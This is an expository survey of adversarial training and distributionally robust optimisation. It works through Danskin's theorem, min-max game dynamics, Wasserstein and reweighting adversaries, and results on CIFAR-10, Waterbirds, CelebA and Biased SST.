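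For example, let $h = \theta\delta - \delta^2$ with $\delta$ between −10 and 10. At $\theta = 2$ the worst perturbation is $\delta^* = 1$. The worst-case loss is $\theta^2/4$, which has slope 1 at $\theta = 2$. The derivative of $h$ with respect to $\theta$, with $\delta$ held at 1, is also 1. A small change in $\theta$ moves the worst $\delta$, but $h$ is flat in $\delta$ at its maximum, so the change in $\delta$ has no first-order effect on the loss.

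Neural networks don't meet these conditions exactly. Many use ReLU units, which output the larger of their input and zero, so the loss has kinks. Gradient ascent also finds only local maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems. They argued that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region, so the update should at least lower the loss on the adversarial example it was computed from. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply when the adversary fails to find the maximum, but justifies the method by its results in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

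Training can also stop altogether if the adversary fails to find the worst input. Consider the loss $\max(\theta x, 0)^2$ with $x$ between −1 and 1, which is similar to an example in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). At $\theta = 1$, the worst input is $x=1$, where the gradient with respect to $\theta$ is 2, so the classifier should lower $\theta$. But the loss is zero for every negative $x$, so an adversary that starts at $x=-0.5$ and follows the gradient stays there. The gradient with respect to $\theta$ is also zero at that point, so $\theta$ never changes.

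### When several inputs are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues concluded from Danskin's theorem that stepping against the gradient at any one worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, provided that gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, gave a counterexample showing that this step can raise the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate.

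The theorem takes a maximum over $\Delta^*(\theta)$, so when several perturbations tie for the worst, a step that uses the gradient for only one of them can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose that the loss is $\theta_1 + 2\theta_2$ under perturbation A and $\theta_1 - 2\theta_2$ under perturbation B, and that these are the worst perturbations at $\theta = (1, 0)$, where both losses are 1. The gradient under A is $(1,2)$, and a step of size 0.1 against it leads to $(0.9, -0.2)$. The loss under A falls to 0.5, but the loss under B rises to 1.3, which is the new worst case. A smaller step also raises the worst-case loss, but by less. Danskin's formula with $r = (-1,-2)$ gives the larger of −5 and 3, which is positive and so correctly indicates an increase. Moving in the direction $(-1, 0)$ would have lowered both losses.

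Exact ties may be rare, but a near-tie has the same effect unless steps are tiny. If B's loss had started at 0.95, the same step would have raised it to 1.25.

Latorre and colleagues proposed a method, Danskin's Descent Direction, that uses several maximisers to choose an update. The set of maximisers can be infinite, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, so the method approximates the best direction from a finite number of them. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, the method was more stable than the standard loop and raised robustness faster early in training. The standard loop still did better for networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling signals inside a network, and Latorre and colleagues said that current theory cannot explain this. The error in the proof has therefore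 given practitioners little reason so far to abandon the standard update.

### Why the players can circle each other

Correct gradients are not enough for the players to settle down. In the game $f(a,b) = ab$, one player chooses $a$ to minimise $f$ and the other chooses $b$ to maximise it. The point $a=b=0$ is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing its choice alone. If both take a gradient step of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

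$$a' = a - \eta b, \qquad b' = b + \eta a,$$

and squaring and adding gives

$$a'^2 + b'^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(a^2 + b^2).$$

The distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ at every step, and the players spiral outward. At $\eta = 0.1$, they are about 1.64 times as far away after 100 steps. Taking turns, as in the standard loop, stops this growth for small step sizes, but the players then circle the equilibrium without getting closer. Some methods with a learned reweighting adversary still update both players at once.

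Giving the adversary more steps can help. Suppose $b$ must stay between −1 and 1 and the adversary finishes its search before each move by the other player. The adversary chooses $b=1$ when $a$ is positive and $b=-1$ when $a$ is negative, so the worst-case value is $|a|$. Gradient steps move $a$ steadily towards zero and then keep it within one step of zero. If the step size shrinks over time, $a$ converges.

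Giving the adversary more steps doesn't help if the classifier refits fully to each attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) studied a linear classifier in a game where each player in turn makes its best reply to the other's last move. They call a feature non-robust if the adversary can move it at least as far as its average distance from zero. Suppose a feature averages 0.3 in the positive class and −0.3 in the negative class, and the adversary can move it by 0.5. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the adversary shifts the positive class's average to −0.2. The classifier fits the shifted data and makes the weight negative. The adversary then shifts the positive class's average to 0.8, and the weight becomes positive again.

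Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next. They also showed that the whole classifier does not converge when there are enough weak features, the adversary can move each by more than twice its average, and the penalty on large weights is strong enough.

The same game has an equilibrium, and every equilibrium selects the same classifier, which gives non-robust features no weight. In the example's equilibrium, the adversary shifts the feature's average by 0.3, to zero. The feature then carries no information, so the classifier ignores it, and the adversary gains nothing from any other shift. A classifier can reach this equilibrium by minimising the worst-case loss directly. For small weights $w$, the feature adds $0.2\,w$ to that loss when $w$ is positive and $0.8\,|w|$ when it is negative, so the loss is lowest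 at $w = 0$ and small steps lead there. Real training also takes small steps, so the cycling result shows a danger of replying too fully to each attack but doesn't prove that ordinary adversarial training cycles.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on details of the game. Balcan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Pinot and others, in which two deterministic players have no Nash equilibrium. The adversary in the earlier work leaves an input unchanged if it cannot change the prediction, whereas the adversary in Balcan and colleagues' game perturbs it anyway, as in the standard adversarial training loop.

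Liu and colleagues proved that a solution in which the classifier moves first and the adversary replies exists for a Wasserstein set with added reweighting. The proof assumes that the loss is continuous and does not grow too fast, and that the parameters come from a closed and bounded set. Their proof that a Nash equilibrium exists also requires the loss to be convex in the parameters, which is generally not true for neural networks. The order of play therefore also matters for whether a solution exists. Neither theorem shows that the training loop finds the solution.

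### Penalties that make the adversary weak

A strong penalty removes several of these difficulties. Subtracting $\lambda|z-x|^2$ from the loss bends it downwards, and if $\lambda$ is large enough the adversary faces a single hill with one top. Let $L$ be the fastest rate at which the loss's input gradient can change. The condition is then

$$\lambda > L/2.$$

When $2\lambda > L$, the adversary's problem has a single maximum, which gradient ascent finds quickly, and Danskin's theorem gives the true gradient of the robust objective. Sinha and colleagues proved that the classifier then approaches a stationary point of this objective, even if the loss is not convex in $\theta$. The average squared gradient falls like $1/\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ updates, apart from an error that further updates do not remove. If the adversary always stops within $s$ of its maximum, that error is proportional to $s/(2\lambda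 - L)$, so it grows as $\lambda$ approaches $L/2$. The proof needs a smooth loss, so it excludes ReLU networks, for which finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard. Sinha and colleagues recommended smooth units instead.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, point out what this guarantee costs. At the adversary's maximum, the pull of the loss balances the pull of the penalty, so the distance that an input moves is

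$$|z - x| = \frac{|\nabla_z \ell(z)|}{2\lambda}.$$

If $\lambda > L/2$, the adversary moves each input by less than $|\nabla_z \ell|/L$. With a gradient of norm 10 and $L = 1000$, for example, no input moves further than 0.01. $L$ is hard to compute for a deep network. Even for the simpler constant that limits how fast a network's output changes, the upper bounds for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, are around a million. Choosing $\lambda$ to satisfy the theorem may therefore produce an adversary that barely moves the data, which makes training close to ERM. Penalties used in practice are much smaller than the theorem requires, so the adversary is strong but its problem has many local maxima.

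Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues adapted a standard bound to measure the cost of solving that harder problem imperfectly. It assumes that the loss is convex in $\theta$, and it applies to the average of the parameters over $H$ updates. The gap between their worst-case objective and the lowest possible one is at most

$$\frac{G\,|\theta_0 - \theta^*|}{\sqrt{H}} + (\text{average shortfall of the adversary}),$$

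where $G$ is the largest possible gradient in $\theta$, $\theta_0$ is the starting point and $\theta^*$ is the best solution. More updates shrink the first term only. The classifier therefore needs an adversary that is both free to move the data and good at finding the worst place to move it.

Another option is to adjust the penalty during training. Liu and colleagues raise $\lambda$ when inputs move further on average than the budget allows and lower it when they move less. In *Distributionally Robust Schrödinger Bridge*, Sul, Theodoropoulos and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule to train a random process that must carry a range of starting distributions to one target. They note that each of their alternating updates takes only finitely many steps, which does not establish convergence of the whole problem.

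### Wasted movement

The standard loop handles each example independently, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues showed that this can waste the adversary's budget. Their example has two training points, a penalty of $\lambda=3$, and a loss with two peaks, the higher one on the left. Point 1 climbs from $(-1, 1)$ to $(2.17, 1.98)$, and point 2 climbs from $(1,-1)$ to $(-3.96, -2.00)$. The points cross over, and the squared distances they move add up to 36.6. Swapping their destinations would give the same set of perturbed inputs but reduce this total by 8.6, to 28.0, which would lower the penalty by about 26.

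An adversary's map is cyclically monotone if reshuffling the destinations among any group of training points cannot reduce the total squared distance the points move. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues proved that the best adversary's map always has this property. They measured the waste in other maps by the Monge gap, which is the average squared distance a map moves the points minus the smallest average that would produce the same perturbed data. A map falls short of the best adversary by at least $\lambda$ times its Monge gap. Independent ascent with small steps never causes this waste when there is a single feature, but the example shows that it can with two.

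The swap achieves only part of the possible gain. The adversary's objective, the loss minus the penalty summed over the two points, is about 518 after independent ascent, about 543 after the swap, and about 807 if both points go to the left-hand destination. Point 1 climbed the lower peak because it started on that slope, and independent ascent gave it no information about the better peak that point 2 had found.

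Multi-start particle ascent, the first of two repairs that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues propose, moves each training point to the best destination found for any point in the batch, after counting the training point's own penalty for moving there. Ascent then resumes from the new positions, and the two steps alternate for a few rounds. Several points may move to the same destination. The final map is cyclically monotone on the batch, and for any positive $\lambda$, the probability that it is nearly optimal approaches 1 as the batch grows. Each round compares every training point with every candidate destination, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the batch size.

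The other repair trains one network to move all the data. A classical theorem identifies cyclically monotone maps with gradients of convex functions. In one dimension, the gradient of a convex function never decreases as the input increases, so two points cannot cross, and the theorem extends this idea to many dimensions. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues therefore built a network whose output is always convex in its input and used its gradient as the adversary's map. The adversary's ascent steps adjust the network's weights instead of individual inputs, and the map also applies to inputs outside the batch. Such networks are hard to train, and the method needed carefully chosen starting weights and step sizes that adapt to the curvature.

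### Image classification and pole balancing

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared these adversaries on CIFAR-10, starting from a network already trained on the original pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures each classifier labelled correctly. AutoAttack is a set of strong attacks, one of which does not use gradients. Here it could change each picture by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 contain photographs that other researchers collected later. The last column gives the average accuracy over 15 corruptions, such as noise and blur, at five severities each.

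| Training method | Original test set | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | CIFAR-10.2 | Corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.1 | 0.2 | 87.1 | 83.1 | 81.9 |
| Independent ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 80.3 | 76.2 | 79.2 |
| Unconstrained network as the map | 89.5 | 44.3 | 80.0 | 75.7 | 77.3 |
| Reassignment | 91.4 | 54.5 | 82.2 | 78.5 | 83.2 |
| Gradient of a convex network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 82.8 |

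The convex network did much better than the unconstrained one, so the improvement came from the structure of the map rather than from using a network. Its estimated Monge gap was also thousands of times smaller than that of independent ascent. The comparison with reassignment is less controlled because reassignment took 30 ascent steps per batch and independent ascent took 20. The two repairs needed about three times the training time of independent ascent.

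The gains on new photographs are only over other robust methods. ERM was more accurate than every adversarially trained classifier, by at least 4.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.0 on CIFAR-10.2. On corrupted photographs, the two repairs were slightly more accurate than ERM on average. They were less accurate than ERM at the lowest severity, and their advantage was largest at the highest, where the convex network scored 74.0% and ERM 68.4%. Solving the inner problem better therefore made the classifier more robust to attacks and severe corruption, but it didn't remove the loss of accuracy on ordinary new photographs.

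The perturbations also worked against other classifiers. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a convex-network adversary against one image network and applied its perturbed pictures, unchanged, to eight others. Of the pictures the first network got wrong, four networks of the same design also misclassified 82% to 91%, and four of a different design misclassified 73% to 81%. This suggests that many of the weaknesses the adversary finds are common to networks trained on these data.

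The control experiment was to balance a pole on a moving cart. The pole's mass and length varied within set ranges during training, and the adversary could change both. Each trial lasted at most 1,000 steps. For $\lambda = 1$, the table gives the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart went too far.

| Test conditions | ERM | Independent ascent | Reassignment | Gradient of a convex network |
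|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 186 | 342 | 570 | 829 |
| Heavier pole | 179 | 279 | 426 | 725 |
| Shorter pole | 156 | 236 | 342 | 562 |
| Stronger gravity | 158 | 238 | 340 | 473 |

The three harder conditions lie outside the training range, and the adversary could not change gravity. The improvement in these conditions is therefore evidence that adversarial training protects against more than the exact shifts in the game. However, the ERM controller failed after 186 steps even in the original settings, so part of the difference comes from learning the task better, which would help under any conditions.

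### Stronger adversaries and growing budgets

An adversary must also be flexible enough to use its budget well. In the convex network, one component moves pictures along a fixed number of directions and accounts for most of the movement. Increasing the number of directions from 16 to 512, with the rest of the design unchanged, raised the resulting classifier's accuracy against a PGD attack from 47.6% to 58.1%. With 32 directions, doubling the width of the other layers raised accuracy only from 52.4% to 53.5%. A much larger network reached 57.3% with only 8 directions, but it had more than three times as many parameters as the small network with 512 directions and took about 60% longer to train.

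Raising the number of ascent steps per batch from 20 to 50 also helped, but by less, increasing accuracy under AutoAttack from 57.7% to 58.8%. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues got 58.9% with only 20 steps by strengthening the adversary during training. They lowered $\lambda$ from 60 to 30 in five stages and kept both networks' weights from one stage to the next. The classifier therefore trained on mild shifts first, and the adversary's map never had to change a lot at once. Training with a large budget from the start can leave a classifier stuck in a poor region of parameter space.

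The schedule's advantage over the fixed penalty is about one percentage point, and the comparison may not be exact. The annealed map is described as having 128 directions, but the fixed-penalty result of 57.7% seems to come from a map with 512. The schedule made almost no difference on the new photographs of CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2.

### Robust overfitting

Long adversarial training can make a classifier less robust to attacks on new data while its robustness on the training data keeps improving. Rice, Wong and Kolter drew attention to this problem, called robust overfitting, in 2020. They found that robustness on test data starts to fall shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate, and that the usual remedies, such as regularisation and data augmentation, do no better than stopping early.

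Liu and colleagues found the same decline in Wasserstein training and attributed much of it to the difference between a finite training sample and the distribution it comes from. Their method, statistically robust Wasserstein DRO, allows for that difference with a second budget. The adversary first moves the inputs within a Wasserstein budget and then reweights the moved examples within a KL budget $\gamma$. The KL divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one used earlier, so it averages over the original equal weights instead of the adversary's weights. The worst-case weights are then

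$$p_i \propto \frac{1}{c - \ell_i},$$

where the constant $c$ is larger than every loss and the budget determines its value. For the earlier losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.0 and a budget of 0.1, the weights are about 17%, 17%, 20% and 47%. The average loss rises from 0.675 to about 1.06.

Liu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the loss on the true distribution is no higher than this training loss. With $n$ training examples, the chance of failure is at most

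$$e^{-\gamma n}\left(\frac{4}{r}\right)^{m},$$

where $r$ is a small radius that depends on the Wasserstein budget and $m$ is the number of balls of that radius needed to cover the data space. The bound is useful only if $\gamma n$ exceeds $m\log(4/r)$. Liu and colleagues argue that this is less demanding than it looks, because real images vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, about 26 for CIFAR-10. But just two cells per dimension would already give $2^{26}$, or 67 million, cells, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures. The theorem explains why the method should work with enough data, and the evidence for the sizes used in practice is experimental.

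Liu and colleagues trained each method for 200 passes through the data, with three random seeds, and tested it with a ten-step attack. The table gives accuracy under attack at the best point during training and at the end.

| Dataset and method | Best | Final | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard loop | 52.9% | 45.2% | 7.8 |
| CIFAR-10, statistically robust | 52.0% | 48.6% | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, standard loop | 29.4% | 21.9% | 7.5 |
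| CIFAR-100, statistically robust | 29.0% | 23.1% | 5.9 |

The new method more than halved the decline on CIFAR-10 and had a higher final accuracy on both datasets. But its best accuracy was slightly lower than the standard loop's, so a designer who can stop the standard loop at the right moment gains nothing on this measure. Finding that moment requires separate validation data, because the best figures in the table come from the test set. Robustness also reduced accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, to 83.3% from the standard loop's 84.8%. Doubling $\gamma$ to 0.2 reduced it further, to 80.4%.

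A shortage of data may not be the only cause of robust overfitting. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) starts from the error rate instead of the smooth training loss and gives the two players different objectives. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, this change eliminated robust overfitting and gave about the same robustness as the best existing methods. If that result holds more widely, robust overfitting comes partly from the loss that both players share in the standard loop, and a larger uncertainty set is not the only way to prevent it.

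## Planted shifts: adversaries that reweight the data

Experimenters can most easily check whether the game protects against a real change in the data when they know exactly what the change is. They take data with a known spurious feature, train a classifier on them, and measure its accuracy on the rare examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Most of these experiments use reweighting adversaries, and the main experiments date from 2019 to 2022. Newer methods have since overtaken the adversaries described first below, but researchers still use several of the datasets.

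### Four datasets

| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | A rare group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land, 1.2% of training pictures |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | Blond men, 0.85% |
| Biased SST | Positive or negative film review | "So," at the start | Positive reviews with "so,", 2.5% |
| FDCL18 | Hateful, abusive, normal or spam tweet | Dialect | Some groups have under 100 test tweets |

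CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of them show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network on this dataset, and it classified 94.8% of test photographs correctly but only 41.1% of those in the group it handled worst.

Michel and colleagues made Biased SST in 2021 from a standard set of film-review sentences. They put "so," in front of 95% of the negative sentences and 5% of the positive ones, a change that does not affect what a sentence means. Their 2022 paper describes the token as a sign of positive reviews, but its appendix lists positive reviews with "so," as a rare group, which matches the 2021 design. In the test data, half the sentences in each class have the token, so every combination of class and token is large enough to measure.

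FDCL18 contains about 100,000 tweets. Earlier research had found that toxicity labels in such data correlate with markers of minority dialects. An automatic classifier sorted the tweets into four varieties of English, which combine with the four labels to make 16 groups. Nobody planted the correlations in CelebA or FDCL18, but the experimenters chose the groups, so they still know that they are testing a shift from the training mixture to the worst group alone.

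### One weight per group

In group DRO, the worst mixture of the known groups puts all its weight on the group with the highest loss. Sagawa and colleagues did not make the adversary jump to that group at every step, because an earlier algorithm that did so was unstable in some of their settings. Their adversary keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group. Each step picks a group $g$ at random, draws an example from it with loss $\ell$, and makes the updates

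$$q_g \leftarrow q_g\, e^{\eta_q \ell}, \qquad q \leftarrow \frac{q}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla_\theta \ell.$$

With two equally weighted groups and $\eta_q = 0.1$, an example from the first group with a loss of 2 multiplies that group's weight by about 1.22, which gives the group 55% of the total weight after rescaling. These are the exponential weights of the earlier theory, except that they build up throughout training. Training with this method took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

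### Why large networks also need strong regularisation

Once a large network fits every training example, the loss is close to zero in every group, so the adversary has no high-loss group to upweight. On CelebA with standard settings, group DRO and ERM had the same worst-group test accuracy.

Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. They either raised the usual penalty on large weights by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 or stopped training early. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test pictures.

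| Settings | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong weight penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ERM worse. When a network cannot fit every example, ERM concentrates the errors in the smallest groups, where they add little to the average loss. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 35.7% even on the training pictures, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. The penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO kept most of its advantage on new pictures.

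On Waterbirds, the remaining gap was 15.4 percentage points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the size of the group and $C$ is a tunable constant, so a group 100 times smaller gets an adjustment ten times larger. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

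A simpler alternative is to drop the adversary and sample every group equally often. After tuning each method over the same range of penalties, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% with ERM, 88.0% with equal sampling and 91.4% with group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%, respectively. Equal sampling therefore achieved most of group DRO's gain over ERM on these two datasets, using the same group labels but no adversary.

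The adversary mattered more in natural language inference, where group DRO scored 77.7%, ERM 66.4% and equal sampling 64.8%. Here, equal sampling seems to have put too much weight on the rarest group, at the expense of the others. An adversary avoids this because it lowers a group's relative weight once the classifier does well on it. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is convex, some fixed set of weights gives the same solution as DRO. They also built a non-convex example with two data points where the DRO solution has a worst loss of 0.6 and every set of fixed weights gives 1.0.

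### A thousand groups: AdvShift

When the groups are the classes, reweighting them produces a label shift. Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020), in *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, studied this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A standard network misclassified about 24% of the photographs overall but about 80% in some classes, so a change in class proportions alone could greatly increase its error rate.

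Their method, AdvShift, limits the KL divergence between the adversary's class proportions $\pi$ and the training proportions $p$ to a budget $r$. The adversary's update for each class is

$$\pi \leftarrow \frac{1}{Z}\,\big(\pi\, p^{\alpha}\big)^{1/(1+\alpha)}\, e^{\eta g},$$

where $g$ is an estimate of the loss on the class and $Z$ makes the proportions sum to 1. Inside the budget $\alpha$ is zero, and the rule is the same as in group DRO. Outside it $\alpha$ is positive, and the first factor pulls the class back towards its training share. With $\alpha = 1$, for example, a class whose share has risen from 0.1% to 0.4% goes back to 0.2% before the effect of its loss.

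Zhang and colleagues measured each classifier's error on its worst class proportions within a given KL divergence. For large shifts, AdvShift reduced this error by about 8 percentage points on the training pictures but only about 2.5 on new ones. The best budget was 0.1, and larger ones made training unstable. An adversary with no limit on its shifts either learned so slowly that training amounted to ERM or so fast that training failed.

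The learned weights started out equal, but within a few passes through the data the adversary gave a small fraction of the classes about twice the average weight, and this changed little afterwards. Zhang and colleagues then tried training from the start with fixed proportions, taken from the worst shifts for the ERM network. The resulting classifiers did much worse on the easy classes. They attributed this to the network having to fit difficult patterns too early.

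The weights show which classes a network finds hard, but not why. The difference between 8 and 2.5 points suggests that emphasising those classes helped the network fit its training pictures more than it helped it recognise new ones. The test is also harsh, because a KL divergence of 3 allows an adversary to put all the weight on about 50 of the 1,000 classes, which few real changes of setting would do.

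### An adversary that models the data

Unlike Group DRO and AdvShift, P-DRO, which Michel and colleagues introduced in 2021, doesn't need to know which group each training example belongs to. Its adversary is a generative model, in this case a language model that assigns a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to each pair of sentence and label. The adversary is meant to raise the probability of a whole kind of sentence, such as positive reviews that begin with "so,". Training it directly against the classifier failed, so Michel and colleagues made three changes to the game.

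Importance weights keep the classifier on real data. If the classifier trained on sentences that the adversary wrote, a poor adversary would fill its training set with nonsense. It trains on the original examples instead, and each counts in proportion to

$$\frac{q_\psi(x,y)}{q_{\psi_0}(x,y)},$$

where $q_{\psi_0}$ is the language model fitted to the training data before the game begins. All the weights are 1 at first, so training starts as ERM. The adversary doesn't even have to be a good language model. A much weaker one, which predicted text far less accurately, gave a worst-group accuracy of 43.7% on Biased SST, compared with 35.0% for the original.

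A hard KL limit is difficult to enforce on a large model, so Michel and colleagues replaced it with a penalty of $\tau$ per unit of divergence. The adversary is then trained to approximate the exponentially weighted training distribution.

The third change concerns how to measure closeness. KL divergence depends on the order of its two arguments, and the natural order requires an average over the adversary's own sentences, which makes the gradients very noisy. Michel and colleagues reversed the order. The adversary then minimises

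$$-\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{\ell(x,y)/\tau}\,\log q_\psi(x,y)\big],$$

where $p$ is the training distribution and $Z$ is the average of $e^{\ell/\tau}$. This is ordinary language-model training in which examples that the classifier handles badly count for more. Michel and colleagues called the reversal a rather crude approximation, but it worked in a small test with a linear classifier and two domains, one of them 50 times rarer than the other. ERM and the unmodified game both had a worst-domain accuracy of about 50%. Adding a KL limit raised it to 58.4%, with a standard deviation of 9.3 points across runs. The new objective raised it to 64.3% and cut the standard deviation to 1.3.

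When to stop training mattered just as much. On Biased SST, the model with the best average accuracy on validation data had a worst-group accuracy of zero. Michel and colleagues therefore saved the adversaries from different points in training and picked the classifier with the lowest worst-case error against them, which raised worst-group accuracy to 32%. Picking by the true worst group gave 51%. Their rule also discarded any adversary whose KL divergence exceeded $\log 10$, roughly the divergence of an adversary that puts all its weight on a tenth of the data. An adversary that put all its weight on the positive reviews with "so," would have a divergence of $\log 40$, so the rule would have discarded the shift that the test measures.

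### An adversary that outputs weights

Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, replaced the generative model with a network that outputs a single number $f(x,y)$ for each example. Their method, RP-DRO, turns these numbers into weights within each batch of $n$ examples:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{f(x_i,y_i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{f(x_j,y_j)}}.$$

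The classifier minimizes the weighted loss $\sum_i w_i \ell_i$, while the adversary maximizes that loss minus a KL penalty $\tau\sum_i w_i\log(n w_i)$. A softmax over each batch turns the adversary's outputs into weights, so if it outputs 0, 0, 0 and 2 for a batch of four, the last example gets 71% of the weight. The adversary can be any ordinary classifier network, so the method also works for images, where a generative adversary had proved too slow.

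The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over five runs. Loss-based reweighting is the exact KL adversary, whose weights depend only on each example's loss. The last row is group DRO with group labels for both the training and validation data.

| Method | Biased SST | FDCL18 | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.2% | 19.6% | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| Loss-based reweighting | 28.1% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
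| P-DRO | 35.0% | 30.3% | – | – |
| RP-DRO | 50.7% | 53.5% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Group-informed training | 67.7% | 55.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

RP-DRO closed 95% of the gap between ERM and group-informed training on FDCL18 and 74% on Biased SST, but only about 30% on each of the image datasets. Its lead over loss-based reweighting on Waterbirds is smaller than the variation between runs. Biased SST and CelebA have two classes each, so random guessing would score 50% in every group. RP-DRO's 50.7% on the worst group of Biased SST therefore means that the classifier no longer got that group systematically wrong, but did no better than chance on it. Its average accuracy on Biased SST fell from 95.1% to 86.6%.

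A few group labels can help as much as a learned adversary. In the 2021 experiments on FDCL18, choosing the ERM model by its worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data raised its test score from 19.6% to 34.1%, more than P-DRO reached without group labels. P-DRO's score rose to 47.6% when its model was chosen the same way.

The batch size affects RP-DRO because the weights add up to 1 within each batch. With one example per batch, the method is identical to ERM, and many small batches contain no example from a rare group. Worst-group accuracy on Biased SST was 37.5% with batches of 4 and 44.2% with batches of 64. ERM scored 33.0% in this experiment but 2.2% in the main table, so the gains from the two experiments are not comparable.

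### Why loss-based weights chase mislabelled examples

If a classifier gives the recorded label a probability $\pi_i$, the usual loss is $-\log \pi_i$, so with $\tau = 1$ the exponential weight $e^{\ell_i}$ is $1/\pi_i$. Suppose that 925 of 1,000 reviews are ordinary, and the classifier gives their labels a probability of 0.99. Another 25 belong to a rare group on which it does badly, and their labels get 0.1. The last 50 are mislabelled, and their recorded labels get 0.01. The adversary then puts about 81% of its weight on the mislabelled reviews and 4% on the rare group. The problem is worse with a better classifier, because it gives wrong labels even lower probabilities.

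In 2022, Michel and colleagues replaced some of the labels in Biased SST with random ones. With 10% replaced, which makes about 5% of the labels wrong, the average accuracy of the loss-based methods fell from about 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO lost only about 5 points. With 50% replaced, every method was at chance. They ran each method with a single setting, so better tuning might have narrowed the difference.

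Their explanation was that a network learns a consistent pattern, such as "so," paired with a positive label, more easily than scattered individual errors. Without added noise, the rare group of positive reviews with "so," made up 26% of the tenth of validation examples that the RP-DRO adversary weighted most, but only 9% of the tenth with the highest loss. The other high-loss examples tended to be hard in their own right, like the negative review "so, an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss."

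A large enough network could still learn the loss-based weights, and incomplete training seems to have been the main thing that prevented this. In a small experiment with two domains, Michel and colleagues let the adversary take extra steps between the classifier's updates. Worst-domain accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, and it fell further for larger adversaries. With 100 steps, training did not converge. Updating the classifier and the adversary at the same time can make them cycle, but here it gave the most stable results. Solving the inner problem better had improved robustness for adversaries that alter images. For reweighting adversaries, the exact solution is undesirable because it puts most of the weight on individual hard or mislabelled examples.

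### What has replaced these methods

Group DRO is still a standard comparison. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) uses it as the benchmark for methods that have group labels throughout training. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) identifies early-stopped Group DRO as the most competitive variant.

Most newer methods train in two stages instead of against an adversary. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the field moved to using group labels only for a small validation set. These methods use a preliminary model's losses or mistakes to identify likely minority examples, then retrain on them, often adjusting only the network's last layer. Like loss-based adversaries, they can pick out mislabelled examples instead,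 since those also have high losses.

Their own method, POTER, instead derives the weights from a reference distribution, built from the labelled validation examples with extra weight on the minority groups. It computes the optimal transport distance between the training data and that reference within each class. Every training example gets a score $f_i$ that is high if adding weight to the example would increase this distance, and the example's training weight is proportional to $e^{-f_i/\tau}$. The formula is exponential again, but it tends to give mislabelled examples less weight instead of more. For example, a landbird labelled "waterbird" tends to lie far from the reference waterbirds, so its weight falls.

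POTER then needs only one round of ordinary training. Jo and colleagues reported higher worst-group accuracy than earlier methods on standard benchmarks and under label noise, including noise confined to minority groups. The method requires a validation set with correct labels and known groups, so someone must have identified the shift beforehand.

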